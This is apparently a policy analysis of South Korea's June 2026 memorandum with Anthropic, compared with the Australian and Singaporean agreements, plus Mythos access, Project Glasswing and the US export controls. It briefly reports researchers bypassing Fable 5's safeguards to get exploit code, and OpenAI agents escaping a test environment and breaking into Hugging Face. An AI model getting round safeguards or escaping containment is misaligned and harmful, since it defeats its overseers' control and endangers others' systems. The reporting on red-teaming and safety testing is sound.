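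The practical danger for the ministry in March was that a hostile US administration might obstruct Anthropic's business abroad, or that Korean firms supplying the US military might have to keep Claude out of that work. The dispute was also somewhat reassuring, because a company that kept its restrictions under pressure from the Pentagon was unlikely to drop its safety commitments casually. However, Anthropic might well insist on similar restrictions for the South Korean armed forces.

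The appeals court's reasoning also supports the Korean policy on defence. If a supplier's influence over its model is a risk to its own country's military, it is a greater risk to a foreign military. But this risk is hardly a reason to stop a civilian institute from testing Claude or to refuse information about software flaws.

### The case for combining them

Combining foreign and Korean models let the ministry use foreign ones while Korean ones were still behind, and keep Korean ones for work where losing access would do the most harm. LG had made much the same choice, with its research arm competing to build a national model while its IT arm was adopting Claude.

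The objection is that the two efforts compete. Each Korean business that adopts Claude is one fewer customer for LG, SK Telecom or Upstage, which need customers to find flaws in their models. A minister who appears beside foreign chief executives also gives their products publicity. The ministry could reduce this conflict by leaving out of an Anthropic agreement general promotion and public-sector sales, which the OpenAI MOU already covered. Safety testing and cybersecurity were better subjects because the OpenAI MOU had left them out and Korean developers could learn from the results without losing customers.

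## Settling the form and terms: from the May meeting to the June memorandum

### The meeting of 11 May

On 11 May 2026 the ministry announced its next public meeting with Anthropic, which focused mainly on Mythos. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, met Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global policy, and several of his colleagues from the company. Kim Myung-joo, head of the Korea AI Safety Institute, and Oh Jin-young, a director at KISA, joined Ryu. According to Digital Today, the foreign ministry, the National Intelligence Service, the Financial Services Commission (which regulates the financial industry) and the Financial Security Institute (which helps financial firms protect their systems) also took part.

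The ministry proposed that Anthropic work with Korean security companies and public bodies, and asked for early notice of software flaws. The two sides also discussed the AI Basic Act, safety work between Anthropic and the Korea AI Safety Institute, and ways to stimulate Korea's AI industry. The ministry used the discussion of the Act partly to promote its own work. According to The Asia Business Daily, it told Anthropic that the law was attracting attention abroad as a leading example, and asked the company to share its experience. The only agreed result was to continue working-level talks on using AI models in cybersecurity, according to the summary of the ministry's statement in MLex's *Anthropic, South Korea explore cooperation on AI safety, cyber risks* (2026).

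The guest list shows how far the subject had moved since February. Neither side had disclosed anything about the New Delhi conversation that would obviously concern an intelligence service. The National Intelligence Service has a public-sector role, so its presence suggests that officials were worried about the government's own computers, and the presence of the two financial bodies suggests a similar worry about banks. The foreign ministry probably came because access to Mythos depended partly on Washington. Digital Today's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos* cites reports that the White House opposed giving the model to more organisations.

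Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model fairly clearly caused the shift. On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair software flaws. By early May Korean officials were treating the model as a possible threat to existing defences, and on 8 May Bae met Korean AI companies to discuss how to respond.

Attendance is weak evidence of influence, since agencies often send someone just to listen. Only the ministry signed in June, so the other agencies made no commitments. The reported terms included finance but nothing specific to government computers.

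### Why the MOU waited until June

The ministry had wanted an MOU since the New Delhi meeting. According to Digital Today, it planned to formalise the cooperation once Anthropic had appointed someone to run its Korean office. Anthropic had promised to open the office in early 2026, but the opening was delayed, and so was the MOU. In May a ministry official expected the office to open in June and said the MOU would then "show concrete progress".

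So the ministry already wanted a signed document when its official played down the talks in March. It is still unclear how much of the content the ministry had worked out by then.

Waiting for the office was questionable, because an MOU does not need a local office and the wait made the signing date depend on Anthropic's hiring and property arrangements. Australia signed on 1 April, while Anthropic was still preparing to open in Sydney. If the ministry had also signed then, it would have had an agreed list of contacts when Mythos appeared a week later.

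By May some officials also saw the MOU as a step towards access to Mythos. Kim, the head of the Korea AI Safety Institute, said that countries with Anthropic agreements, such as Japan and Canada, had not got into Project Glasswing, and that South Korea still had "the MOU hurdle" to clear first. South Korean organisations turned out not to need an agreement to join. KISA, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom had all confirmed their participation by 4 June, two weeks before the MOU was signed (Ko, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and KISA join Anthropic's Project Glasswing*).

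### The signing

Reports differ on whether the two sides signed on 17 or 18 June. Digital Today's English article says the ministry announced the MOU on Wednesday, which was 17 June, and Anthropic's announcement is dated the same day. 김's ZDNet Korea article and the Electronic Times give the date as 18 June.

The correct date for the signing is 18 June, which the Electronic Times gives in its caption to the ministry's photograph of the event. Digital Today gives the day as Wednesday, but it also reports that the Seoul office opened "the previous day". The office opened on 17 June, which puts the signing on the 18th. Anthropic published its page on the office opening first and added the details of the MOU a day later, according to a note at the foot of the page.

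A second agreement makes the dates easier to confuse. Bernama's *S. Korea Becomes 4th Country To Forge AI Security Alliance With OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 17 June the ministry announced an MOU between the Korea AI Safety Institute and OpenAI that also covers safety evaluation suited to the Korean language. Anthropic's MOU is with the ministry rather than the institute.

Lee Do-gyu, who heads the ministry's information and communications policy office, signed for the Korean side, and Chris Ciauri, Anthropic's global lead, signed for the company. Digital Today spells Ciauri's name "Chaouli". Both signatories rank well below Bae and Amodei, whose conversation started the process. A signatory's rank does not change what an MOU requires, but it gives some indication of who will handle problems, such as the company missing a meeting. Lee and Ciauri signed six days after the US export-control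 directive cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The text of the MOU does not appear to be public. Outsiders know about it only from the ministry's announcement, as reported by Korean newspapers, and from two sentences by Anthropic.

### What the MOU covers

One of the five items in the ministry's announcement is a study of how AI affects cyber attack and defence. Mythos illustrates why the two belong together, since the ability to find a flaw helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to break in. None of the accounts covers who will write the study or whether anyone outside the ministry will read it.

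The MOU also includes an assessment of safety and misuse risks in Korean. Misuse is when a person gets harmful help from the model, for example in planning a fraud, while safety also covers harm that the model causes without anyone asking for it. Developers do much of their safety work in English, so a model that behaves well in English may not do so in Korean. The MOU also covers red-team evaluation of AI agents, in which examiners deliberately try to make an agent behave harmfully. The Korea AI Safety Institute is the Korean partner for this testing.

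The item on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Both Korean articles use a phrase that literally means "AI vulnerabilities", and 김 and Digital Today add that the work includes the financial sector. The phrase could refer to weaknesses in AI systems, such as a bank's chatbot that a customer can trick into revealing account details, or to flaws in ordinary banking software that an AI model can find. The May meeting's focus on Mythos favours the second reading, though the wording slightly favours the first. The answer affects who would do the work. Testing a chatbot is a job for the Korea AI Safety Institute, while KISA and the Financial Security Institute would deal with flaws in banking software.

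Finally, the two sides are to share expertise and information about cyber threats. The Korean articles add that they will do so promptly, but don't define "promptly". In May the ministry had made a narrower and more useful request, to be told about particular flaws before they were published. No account of the June terms mentions such notice.

It is unclear whether all five items are in the MOU. Digital Today attributes the study, the Korean-language assessment and the agent tests to the MOU, but reports that Lee and Ciauri agreed on flaw-finding and information sharing at a meeting after the signing. The Electronic Times also treats these two items as a further step, in which the ministry made the cooperation more specific. 김, however, presents all five as part of the MOU. If Digital Today has the order right, the flaw-finding item may rest on a conversation rather than a signed document.

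### How each side described it

Anthropic's two sentences begin with public-sector adoption. The ministry's account omits it and begins with cyber attack and defence. Anthropic then turns to safety and cybersecurity, giving Korean-language evaluation and exchanging information on cyber threats as examples, but leaves out AI agents, flaw-finding and finance.

The two accounts agree that the Korea AI Safety Institute will evaluate models in Korean and that the parties will exchange information about threats. It is safest to treat these two points as the core of the agreement and the rest as probable.

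The difference in emphasis is unsurprising, since Anthropic was opening a sales office that week and had good reason to tell government departments that the ministry approved of their using Claude. The ministry, meanwhile, had already agreed on public-sector use with OpenAI, and worry about Mythos was what made an Anthropic agreement newsworthy in Seoul. Anthropic also described its later Singapore agreement in very similar terms, as supporting responsible adoption across the public and private sectors, so the phrase looks more like the company's usual wording than a special Korean commitment.

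Neither side kept strictly to its theme, and both made remarks that were quite commercial for a safety agreement. Lee described the next two or three years as a contest for dominance of the AI market and called the cooperation a driving force for Korean innovation. Ciauri called South Korea one of Anthropic's most important markets in the region.

Anthropic said that week that it would let up to 60 researchers at the National AI Research Lab, a consortium of four Korean universities, use Claude for work on safety and related subjects. This promise was separate from the MOU, and it was the week's easiest to check because it included a specific number. The details the two sides disclosed about the MOU include no numbers.

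### Australia's published text

Australia's memorandum is the best available guide to the form of such a document because the Australian Government published the whole text. It fits on two pages. The title refers to "AI opportunities", and most of the clauses concern the economy: data centres, energy, start-ups, skills and the use of AI in the public service. One short section covers safety.

#### Legal force

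The last section describes the MOU as a statement of intent that is "not intended to have legal effect". It gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing, grants or regulatory decisions. The government remains free to work with other companies, and neither party commits to any later arrangement.

The sentence on preference is the most useful part of the document in practice. A competitor that loses a government contract to Anthropic will suspect that the MOU helped, and officials can cite this sentence in reply. It also protects regulators if a company expects lenient treatment from its government partner. South Korea's ministry would benefit from the same wording because it enforces the AI Basic Act against the company it signed with.

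#### Information and the safety institute

Clause 2.1 provides for technical exchanges with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. Clause 3.1 provides for using Anthropic's Economic Index to study AI's effects on productivity and society. No clause covers unreleased models, software flaws, incidents or confidentiality, and none sets a deadline for sending anything.

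Clause 2.1 is a noun phrase under an opening line about what "the parties intend", so it gives neither side a particular task. Where Anthropic alone is the subject, the text usually says only that the company "will also explore opportunities", "welcomes opportunities" or "intends to take steps towards" something. The firmest wording is in clause 3.3, under which Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the data centre expectations that the government had published on 23 March, nine days before the signing. The text never gives the government a task of its own.

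Anthropic's announcement goes well beyond this. Anthropic (2026) said it would share its findings on the capabilities and risks of new models and take part in joint safety evaluations. It added that the arrangement mirrors those with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, where "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments. The signed text does not promise Australia early access, although a casual reader of the announcement would conclude that it does.

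The Japanese comparison is also doubtful. The Japan AI Safety Institute's notice of its October 2025 agreement with Anthropic, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), describes an exchange of information and good practice on methods for evaluating models but does not mention early access. Anthropic may still give Japan early access, but the agreement as the institute summarised it does not provide for it.

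Australian ministers also overstated what their agreement says. In Ayres and Charlton (2026), *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, refers to "securing investment into Australia's energy grid". In the MOU, Anthropic recognises that more energy supply is important and welcomes talks on infrastructure planning. Readers can compare the minister's claim with the MOU because the text is public, which they cannot do for South Korea.

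#### Money, duration and exit

The MOU does not include a sum of money. On the same day, Anthropic announced A$3 million of partnerships with four Australian research institutions, and press coverage could easily have confused the two. The A$3 million is not part of the MOU. It consists of credits for using Claude, Anthropic's own product.

The text also sets no end date, review date or procedure for leaving. Either party can simply stop, because the MOU has no legal effect, so the missing review date is a more serious gap than the missing exit clause. Without a review date, no official has to check after a year whether the exchanges have taken place, and the MOU can fall out of use without formally ending.

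### Singapore's agreement

Singapore signed its MOU on 14 October 2026, four months after South Korea. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann signed with Chng Kai Fong, the permanent secretary of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The full terms do not appear to be public. The MOU covers safety and evaluation, research into AI's economic impact, responsible adoption by businesses, and use in the public sector, according to *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026).

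The obvious addition since April is incident response, which Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* lists alongside testing standards among the subjects for technical exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions. By then governments had a new reason to ask for it, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that K. Shanmugam, a senior Singaporean minister, had called on AI developers to report cyber incidents promptly.

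Asked about such calls at a press conference, Sellitto, by then Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, said the company would share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can". That wording leaves Anthropic to judge what is responsible. The commitment was also oral, and may be firmer or weaker than whatever the MOU contains.

Sellitto said that Singapore gets no priority access to models before their release. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February. If Singapore's MOU does not include early access despite that investment, South Korea should not assume that its own does.

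Singapore had experience that South Korea was only beginning to acquire. Its institutions had worked with Anthropic on safety since 2023, including on a project that tested models in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. In the week of the signing, Anthropic and Singapore's AI Safety Institute trained officials and civil society experts in evaluating models. Singapore's MOU largely formalized existing work.

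The table compares the three agreements. "Unknown" means that neither party has disclosed the point.

| Clause | South Korea | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 18 June 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Signatories | Head of a ministry policy office; Anthropic's global lead | Industry and science minister; Anthropic's chief executive | Permanent secretary of the digital ministry; an Anthropic co-founder |
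| Full text | Apparently unpublished | Published | Apparently unpublished |
| Legal force | Unknown, presumably none | None | Unknown, presumably none |
| Work with the national safety institute | Evaluation of models and agents, including in Korean | Technical exchanges | Technical exchanges on evaluation and testing standards |
| Information sharing | Cyber threats and expertise | AI capabilities and risks; Economic Index data | Incident response; Economic Index data |
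| Early access to unreleased models | Unknown | No clause | No |
| Public-sector use | In Anthropic's account only | Parties to explore it | Yes |
| Money | No sum announced | No clause | No sum announced |
| Preference in government purchasing | Unknown | Ruled out | Unknown |
| Duration | Unknown | No clause | Unknown |
| Exit | Unknown | No clause | Unknown |

The Korean agreement looks the most specific of the three on testing, since it names both the language and the kind of system to test. But the Korean column is blank for almost everything that would let an outsider hold the parties to the agreement.

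### The choices a negotiator faces

#### Published or private text

Publishing the Korean MOU would have settled most of the doubts about it, with no downside. Readers could have seen whether it covers finding flaws, what "AI vulnerabilities" means and whether public-sector adoption is a commitment or a slogan. Publication would also have restrained both press offices' claims a little.

The better reason for secrecy is that details of how two organisations exchange information about unrepaired flaws could help attackers. But those details belong in a separate protocol, and the Australian text expressly allows for separate arrangements. The weaker reason is that parties may write more candidly if the text is secret. The vagueness of the Australian text is some evidence that publication encourages caution. But if a ministry cannot show anyone what a company promised, it will find it awkward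 to complain when the company breaks that promise.

#### Named deliverables or broad aims

MOUs can include figures. Singapore's May 2026 agreement with OpenAI represents a commitment of more than S$300 million by the company, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, adds that the laboratory it funds comes with roughly 200 jobs and that Anthropic's agreement includes no figure.

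The comparison is slightly unfair, because OpenAI was announcing an investment and Anthropic was promising mainly to cooperate. But safety work also produces results that can be counted. An MOU could provide for testing one model within six months, publishing a summary of the findings, naming a contact on each side, and replying within two working days to urgent questions about a flaw. These steps would require few resources and would show fairly quickly whether the relationship works.

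The main argument for broad aims is that AI changes faster than officials can redraft an agreement. A detailed list from February 2026 would have left out Mythos. The sensible compromise is to define the field broadly and attach a short list of first-year tasks, which the two sides replace when the year ends.

The agreement also needs a term on who may publish test results. Constantin cites an October Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside reviewers may publish. A safety institute that needs the company's permission to report a bad result is in a weak position, and the best time to settle this is before the first test. A fair clause would give the company a fixed number of days to check for dangerous details and correct errors, but no power to stop publication.

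#### A fixed or an open term

An open-ended memorandum saves the work of renewal and stays in force when the minister changes. A fixed term of a year or two forces both sides to review what they have done before they sign again. Renewal is also the ministry's best time to ask for more, because a company would rather avoid headlines about a partner declining to renew.

A fixed term seems clearly better for South Korea. The ministry has several foreign partners and needs an occasion to drop agreements that produce nothing. With a fixed term, the exit clause can be brief. It should cover what each side does with confidential information it already holds and whether tests under way will continue, since these are most likely to cause trouble after a quarrel.

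#### Which body signs

Japan signed through its safety institute, as did South Korea in its agreement with OpenAI. When an institute signs, the people who sign also do the work, and the subject stays narrow. A ministry can bring in KISA and the financial bodies, which the Korea AI Safety Institute cannot direct. But a ministry also pursues industrial policy, and its announcements tend to drift toward it, as Lee's remarks did. The ministry was probably the right signatory for flaw-finding and information about threats, but the testing might have fit better in an agreement between Anthropic and the institute.

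### Publicity or a useful channel?

Critics can fairly object that these MOUs are advertisements, and the timing of the signings supports them. Anthropic signed the Korean MOU the day after opening its Seoul office and the Singaporean one at the launch of its office there. Amodei signed the Australian one on a visit to Canberra during which the company was also announcing partnerships. Governments get a photo of a minister or senior official with a famous company's representatives, the company gets something like an official endorsement in a new market, and neither owes the other anything afterwards.

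The record on access also supports the critics. In May, Japan and Canada had agreements but no place in Project Glasswing, while KISA joined without an agreement. The export-control directive then halted Korean participation, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. No promise from Anthropic, binding or not, could have prevented that.

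Defenders reply that an MOU opens a channel in months, while a law takes years. The Korean timetable supports this. The ministry signed four months after the first meeting, whereas the AI Basic Act took effect 13 months after it passed, and its ordinary fines will not begin before 2027. Even a law with strong powers may not work in practice. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and request access to the most capable models, yet Constantin reports that it has struggled to get that access, including to Mythos.

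The European case supports the defence less than it seems to, because if a regulator with legal powers has trouble getting access, a ministry with a non-binding memorandum depends entirely on the company's goodwill. The case does show that a regulator can have a legal power without having the people to use it. According to Digital Today, Britain's institute was the only body outside the United States with access to Mythos in May. Its long experience of testing models may have contributed more to that access than any document did.

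For contracts, though, the claim about speed is mostly wrong. Naver and LG CNS bought access to Claude, and a ministry that wants to use a commercially available model can do the same. An ordinary purchase will not provide other kinds of cooperation, such as a warning about a new kind of attack or an explanation of why a model fails in Korean. For that, officials need someone at the company who knows them and has permission to talk.

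The ministry's MOU with OpenAI, signed in October 2025, offers a partial test of whether an MOU supplies such a person. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Teams Up with OpenAI on Security Response* reports that in late May 2026, after a meeting with the company, the ministry joined OpenAI's access programme for governments and obtained its latest models. Seven months of contact may have made that easier. But the ministry might have been admitted without the MOU, since OpenAI runs the programme for governments and institutions generally and the MOU did not cover security.

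The May meeting put seven Korean public bodies in touch with Anthropic's policy staff, and KISA joined Project Glasswing, both before South Korea and Anthropic had an MOU. The critics are therefore right that the MOU did not establish contact. The defenders' case depends on whether it maintains contact once Mythos is no longer in the news and the officials who met Sellitto have moved to other posts. Named contacts and a review date would help most with that, but neither side has said that the MOU includes them.

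## Securing access to the strongest model, and losing it

### Why Mythos changed what Seoul wanted

Until April 2026, Korean organisations could buy access to Anthropic's best model. With Mythos, Anthropic chose who got access, and much of the model's value depended on getting it early.

Attackers can exploit mistakes in a program, for instance to read private files, so defenders want to fix these flaws before attackers find them. A model that finds flaws quickly helps defenders only if they get the model, or a list of the flaws it has found, before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. That would give South Korea until sometime between December 2026 and June 2027 to prepare.

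Anthropic reported that its first partners, roughly 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. Anthropic gains commercially from describing its model as formidable, but that many flaws is enough to worry any government with old software in its power stations and banks.

The ministry sought access to the model through Project Glasswing, and in May it asked Anthropic for early notice of the flaws the model found. The Asia Business Daily's *Baek Gung-hoon*, which misspells the minister's name, reports that Bae said on 13 May that people should stop asking whether South Korea would join Glasswing and ask whether it could build a model as good as Mythos. He told reporters the same day that the government was actively seeking entry but need not become fixated on it.

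### Coordinated disclosure and the request for early notice

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to get a flaw repaired before attackers learn of it. It has four steps:

1. **Finding.** A researcher or an AI model finds a suspected flaw, and someone checks that it is real and how serious it is.
2. **Private report.** The finder tells whoever maintains the software, either directly or through a coordinating body such as KISA. They agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away.
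3. **Repair.** The maintainer writes and tests a corrected version, known as a patch. If several products contain the same code, their makers may prepare patches together.
4. **Publication.** The maintainer releases the patch with a description of the flaw, and users install it.

Publishing a flaw protects only the people who install the patch. Attackers also learn that the flaw exists, so an organisation that updates slowly is in more danger after publication than before. Hospitals and power companies are often slow because they cannot switch off their systems whenever a patch arrives.

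The ministry wanted notice after the private report but before publication. With a few days' warning, KISA could identify which Korean organisations run the software, tell them to have staff ready and suggest temporary protection.

The objection is that people who find security flaws normally tell only those who can fix them, because every additional recipient might leak the information. Telling governments is especially risky, since intelligence agencies sometimes use unfixed flaws to break into other people's systems. South Korea's National Intelligence Service attended the May meeting where the ministry made its request. Nothing suggests that the agency wanted the information for that purpose, but if Anthropic agreed, other governments would ask for the same.

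A limited notice would avoid most of this problem. Once a patch was ready, Anthropic could give KISA the product's name, the flaw's severity, the publication date and any temporary protection, but leave out the details an attacker would need. KISA does not write the patch, so it would lose little without those details.

Even if Anthropic were willing, it could not warn KISA about everything Mythos finds, because Glasswing partners use the model on their own software and presumably decide for themselves whom to tell. Anthropic's warnings would mostly concern flaws it had found itself, for example in open-source software. KISA would also need the warnings sorted by urgency. Anthropic said in June that the slow part of the work was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them.

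Anthropic has made more definite promises to the US government than to South Korea. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give its US government partners its cyber threat reports before publication. It also agreed to take part in a clearinghouse, established by a presidential order of 2 June, for information about flaws. The known terms of the Korean MOU provide only for prompt sharing.

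### Project Glasswing and its Korean members

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with an early version of the model, Mythos Preview. On 2 June it announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries that the first group had largely missed, such as power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

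Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and KISA had all confirmed by 4 June that they had joined. These first-hand confirmations are good evidence, but other Korean organisations may have joined without saying so.

None of the four seems to have used the model much before losing it. Hong (2026), in *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*, reported that they had received access but had not yet put the model to practical use. 이 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동*, wrote that they lost access before they could use it in earnest. They had been members for about ten days when they were cut off.

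### The export-control directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. The table shows what happened next and how it affected South Korea.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on Korean users |
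|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government issues the order, and Anthropic suspends both models for all customers | They lose Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 18 June | The ministry and Anthropic sign the MOU | No change |
| 26 June | The US government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations | No change |
| 30 June | The US Commerce Department lifts the controls | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | They regain Fable 5 but get no date for Mythos 5 |
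| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 worldwide and Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations | They get Fable 5.1 only |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens Mythos 5.1 to vetted applicants | They can apparently apply |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Washington time, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

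The Korean members had joined while Glasswing was using Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is therefore unclear why Korean newspapers described the members as cut off from Mythos altogether. At the opening of the Seoul office on 17 June, Chris Ciauri, who signed the MOU the next day, said the situation was changing too quickly for him to give a specific answer about Glasswing. He added only that cooperation continued through models already in service, and that many organisations were using Claude Opus 4.8 to find flaws.

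The American law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official had confirmed the order, and described it as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind. Seoul therefore had little reason to plan for an overnight cut-off, though it knew in May that Washington might limit who got access to Mythos.

#### Why the US government acted

According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing that a flaw could be exploited. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the findings with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to *앤트로픽, 최첨단 AI '페이블' 수출 제한 해결 위해 기술진 백악관 급파* (박, 2026).

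The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other testing companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

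Anthropic's account is more convincing on the technical point, because other researchers who have the Amazon report could repeat Anthropic's comparison. How the dispute ended is also consistent with a narrow problem. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its wider promises to the government may have mattered as much as the classifier.

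Another motive, according to a report by the news site Semafor, was officials' fear that a group linked to China had gained access to the model (cited in Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*).

#### The report about a Korean telecom company

*Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model* (Ju, 2026) summarises a Washington Post story of 15 June. According to White House officials cited in the story, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to admit to Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more had access but did not identify them for several days, and officials began to consider export controls. They also found that a list from Anthropic included a South Korean telecom company they suspected of ties to China. The company reportedly lost its access.

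The Post did not name the company. SK Telecom is the only telecom operator among the four publicly known Korean members, but other operators may have had access without saying so. On 1 July, reporters still counted SK Telecom among the partners waiting for access to return, which is weak evidence that it was not expelled. Ju gives no evidence for the alleged ties and reports no response from Anthropic, the Korean government or any operator.

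The officials had an interest in making Anthropic look careless. Anthropic said in its June announcement that it had expanded Glasswing after several weeks of close work with the US government, which is hard to reconcile with a large group of undisclosed members. In its later timeline, Anthropic attributes the order to the Amazon report and does not mention a Korean company. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials already uneasy about the membership might have reacted more strongly to Amazon's findings.

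The story gives Seoul a reason to find out which Korean organisations Anthropic proposes to admit, and to discuss any doubtful ones with Washington before they get access. If one company alarms American officials, the other Korean members could lose their places, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

#### How the controls ended

Anthropic did most of the negotiating in Washington. It sent senior technical staff there, including co-founder Tom Brown, who had been due to attend the opening in Seoul. Brown and Sarah Heck, the head of public policy, joined talks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Prominent security specialists signed a letter arguing that the order had taken the best models away from defenders when no risk justified doing so.

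In Seoul, Ciauri predicted that the problem would be over within days. Fable 5 returned two weeks later, and Mythos 5 took much longer.

Lutnick wrote to Brown on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The letter also lifted the requirement for "deemed" exports, in which controlled technology is given to a foreigner inside the United States. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

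After that letter, no export rule appears to have kept Mythos 5 from South Korea, yet Korean members still could not use it. Anthropic said it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" on restoring access for other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. In practice, it no longer needed an export licence but was still waiting for American approval of particular users. Anthropic added a note to its page on 1 July saying that access to both models "is now restored", which could easily mislead readers about whether these partners had access.

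A ministry official said on 1 July that the ministry was in touch with Anthropic but had confirmed nothing beyond the company's public announcement, and SK Telecom gave much the same answer, according to *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제…韓 글래스윙 협력 재개되나* (안, 2026). The MOU, then less than two weeks old, had not given the ministry a date it could announce.

### Who can use Mythos now

The same split returned in September, when Fable 5.1 went on sale worldwide but Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to some vetted organisations in the United States. It said it would later add others there and abroad. 김 (2026) points out in *앤트로픽, 최상위 AI '페이블·미토스 5.1' 공개…한국은 페이블만 이용 가능* that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on one coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a modest difference, so Korean companies lost little in ordinary programming.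 Their security teams lost more, because Fable's safeguards block some work that Mythos permits.

Anthropic had meanwhile created another way to get the model's findings. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for scanning software, and said that security companies' tools would soon include it too. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. South Korea benefits from that work even without access to the model, because Korean companies and government offices run much of the same open-source code as everyone else.

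On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given approved security teams versions of Claude with looser safeguards. The combined programme has three levels, and *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, sets out who can apply for each:

- **Defense Access** is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Security companies, corporate security teams, operators of critical infrastructure and individual researchers can apply.
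- **Red Team Access** adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test them. It is open only to organisations for which this is a main part of their work.
- **Specialized Access** adds the riskiest kinds of testing. Allied governments can apply, along with systemically important banks and companies and some security firms.

All three levels include Mythos 5.1. Higher levels have fewer blocks and stricter checks on the user. Every participant must let Anthropic retain data, which could be difficult for a Korean public agency because it would be sending information about weaknesses in its own systems to a foreign company.

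Allied governments are included, so being foreign does not by itself rule out an applicant. KISA looks like a natural candidate for the highest level, and a Korean security company could apply for Defense Access. As of early December 2026, however, no Korean body appears to have publicly confirmed that it has Mythos. Some may have it without saying so, since companies do not always disclose their security tools. The ministry could easily clarify this, and it should, given how publicly Korean organisations announced their entry in June.

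### Seoul's first responses

In the government's first response, a ministry official said it was calmly assessing the facts with Anthropic and discussing what to do in a group led by the National Security Office, which advises the president. On 29 May, two weeks before the cut-off, the government had announced an emergency system under the same office. The office would coordinate the sharing of information about flaws found by AI, and ministries would run situation rooms for the private sector. The plan was useful preparation for a wave of newly discovered flaws, but it could not provide access to a model that Anthropic had switched off.

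Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University's School of Cybersecurity, suggested a stronger response. Lim told Nam that the order showed Washington treating advanced AI as a military-grade asset that only trusted countries would get. Lim said South Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to become one of those countries, since no advanced model can run without semiconductors.

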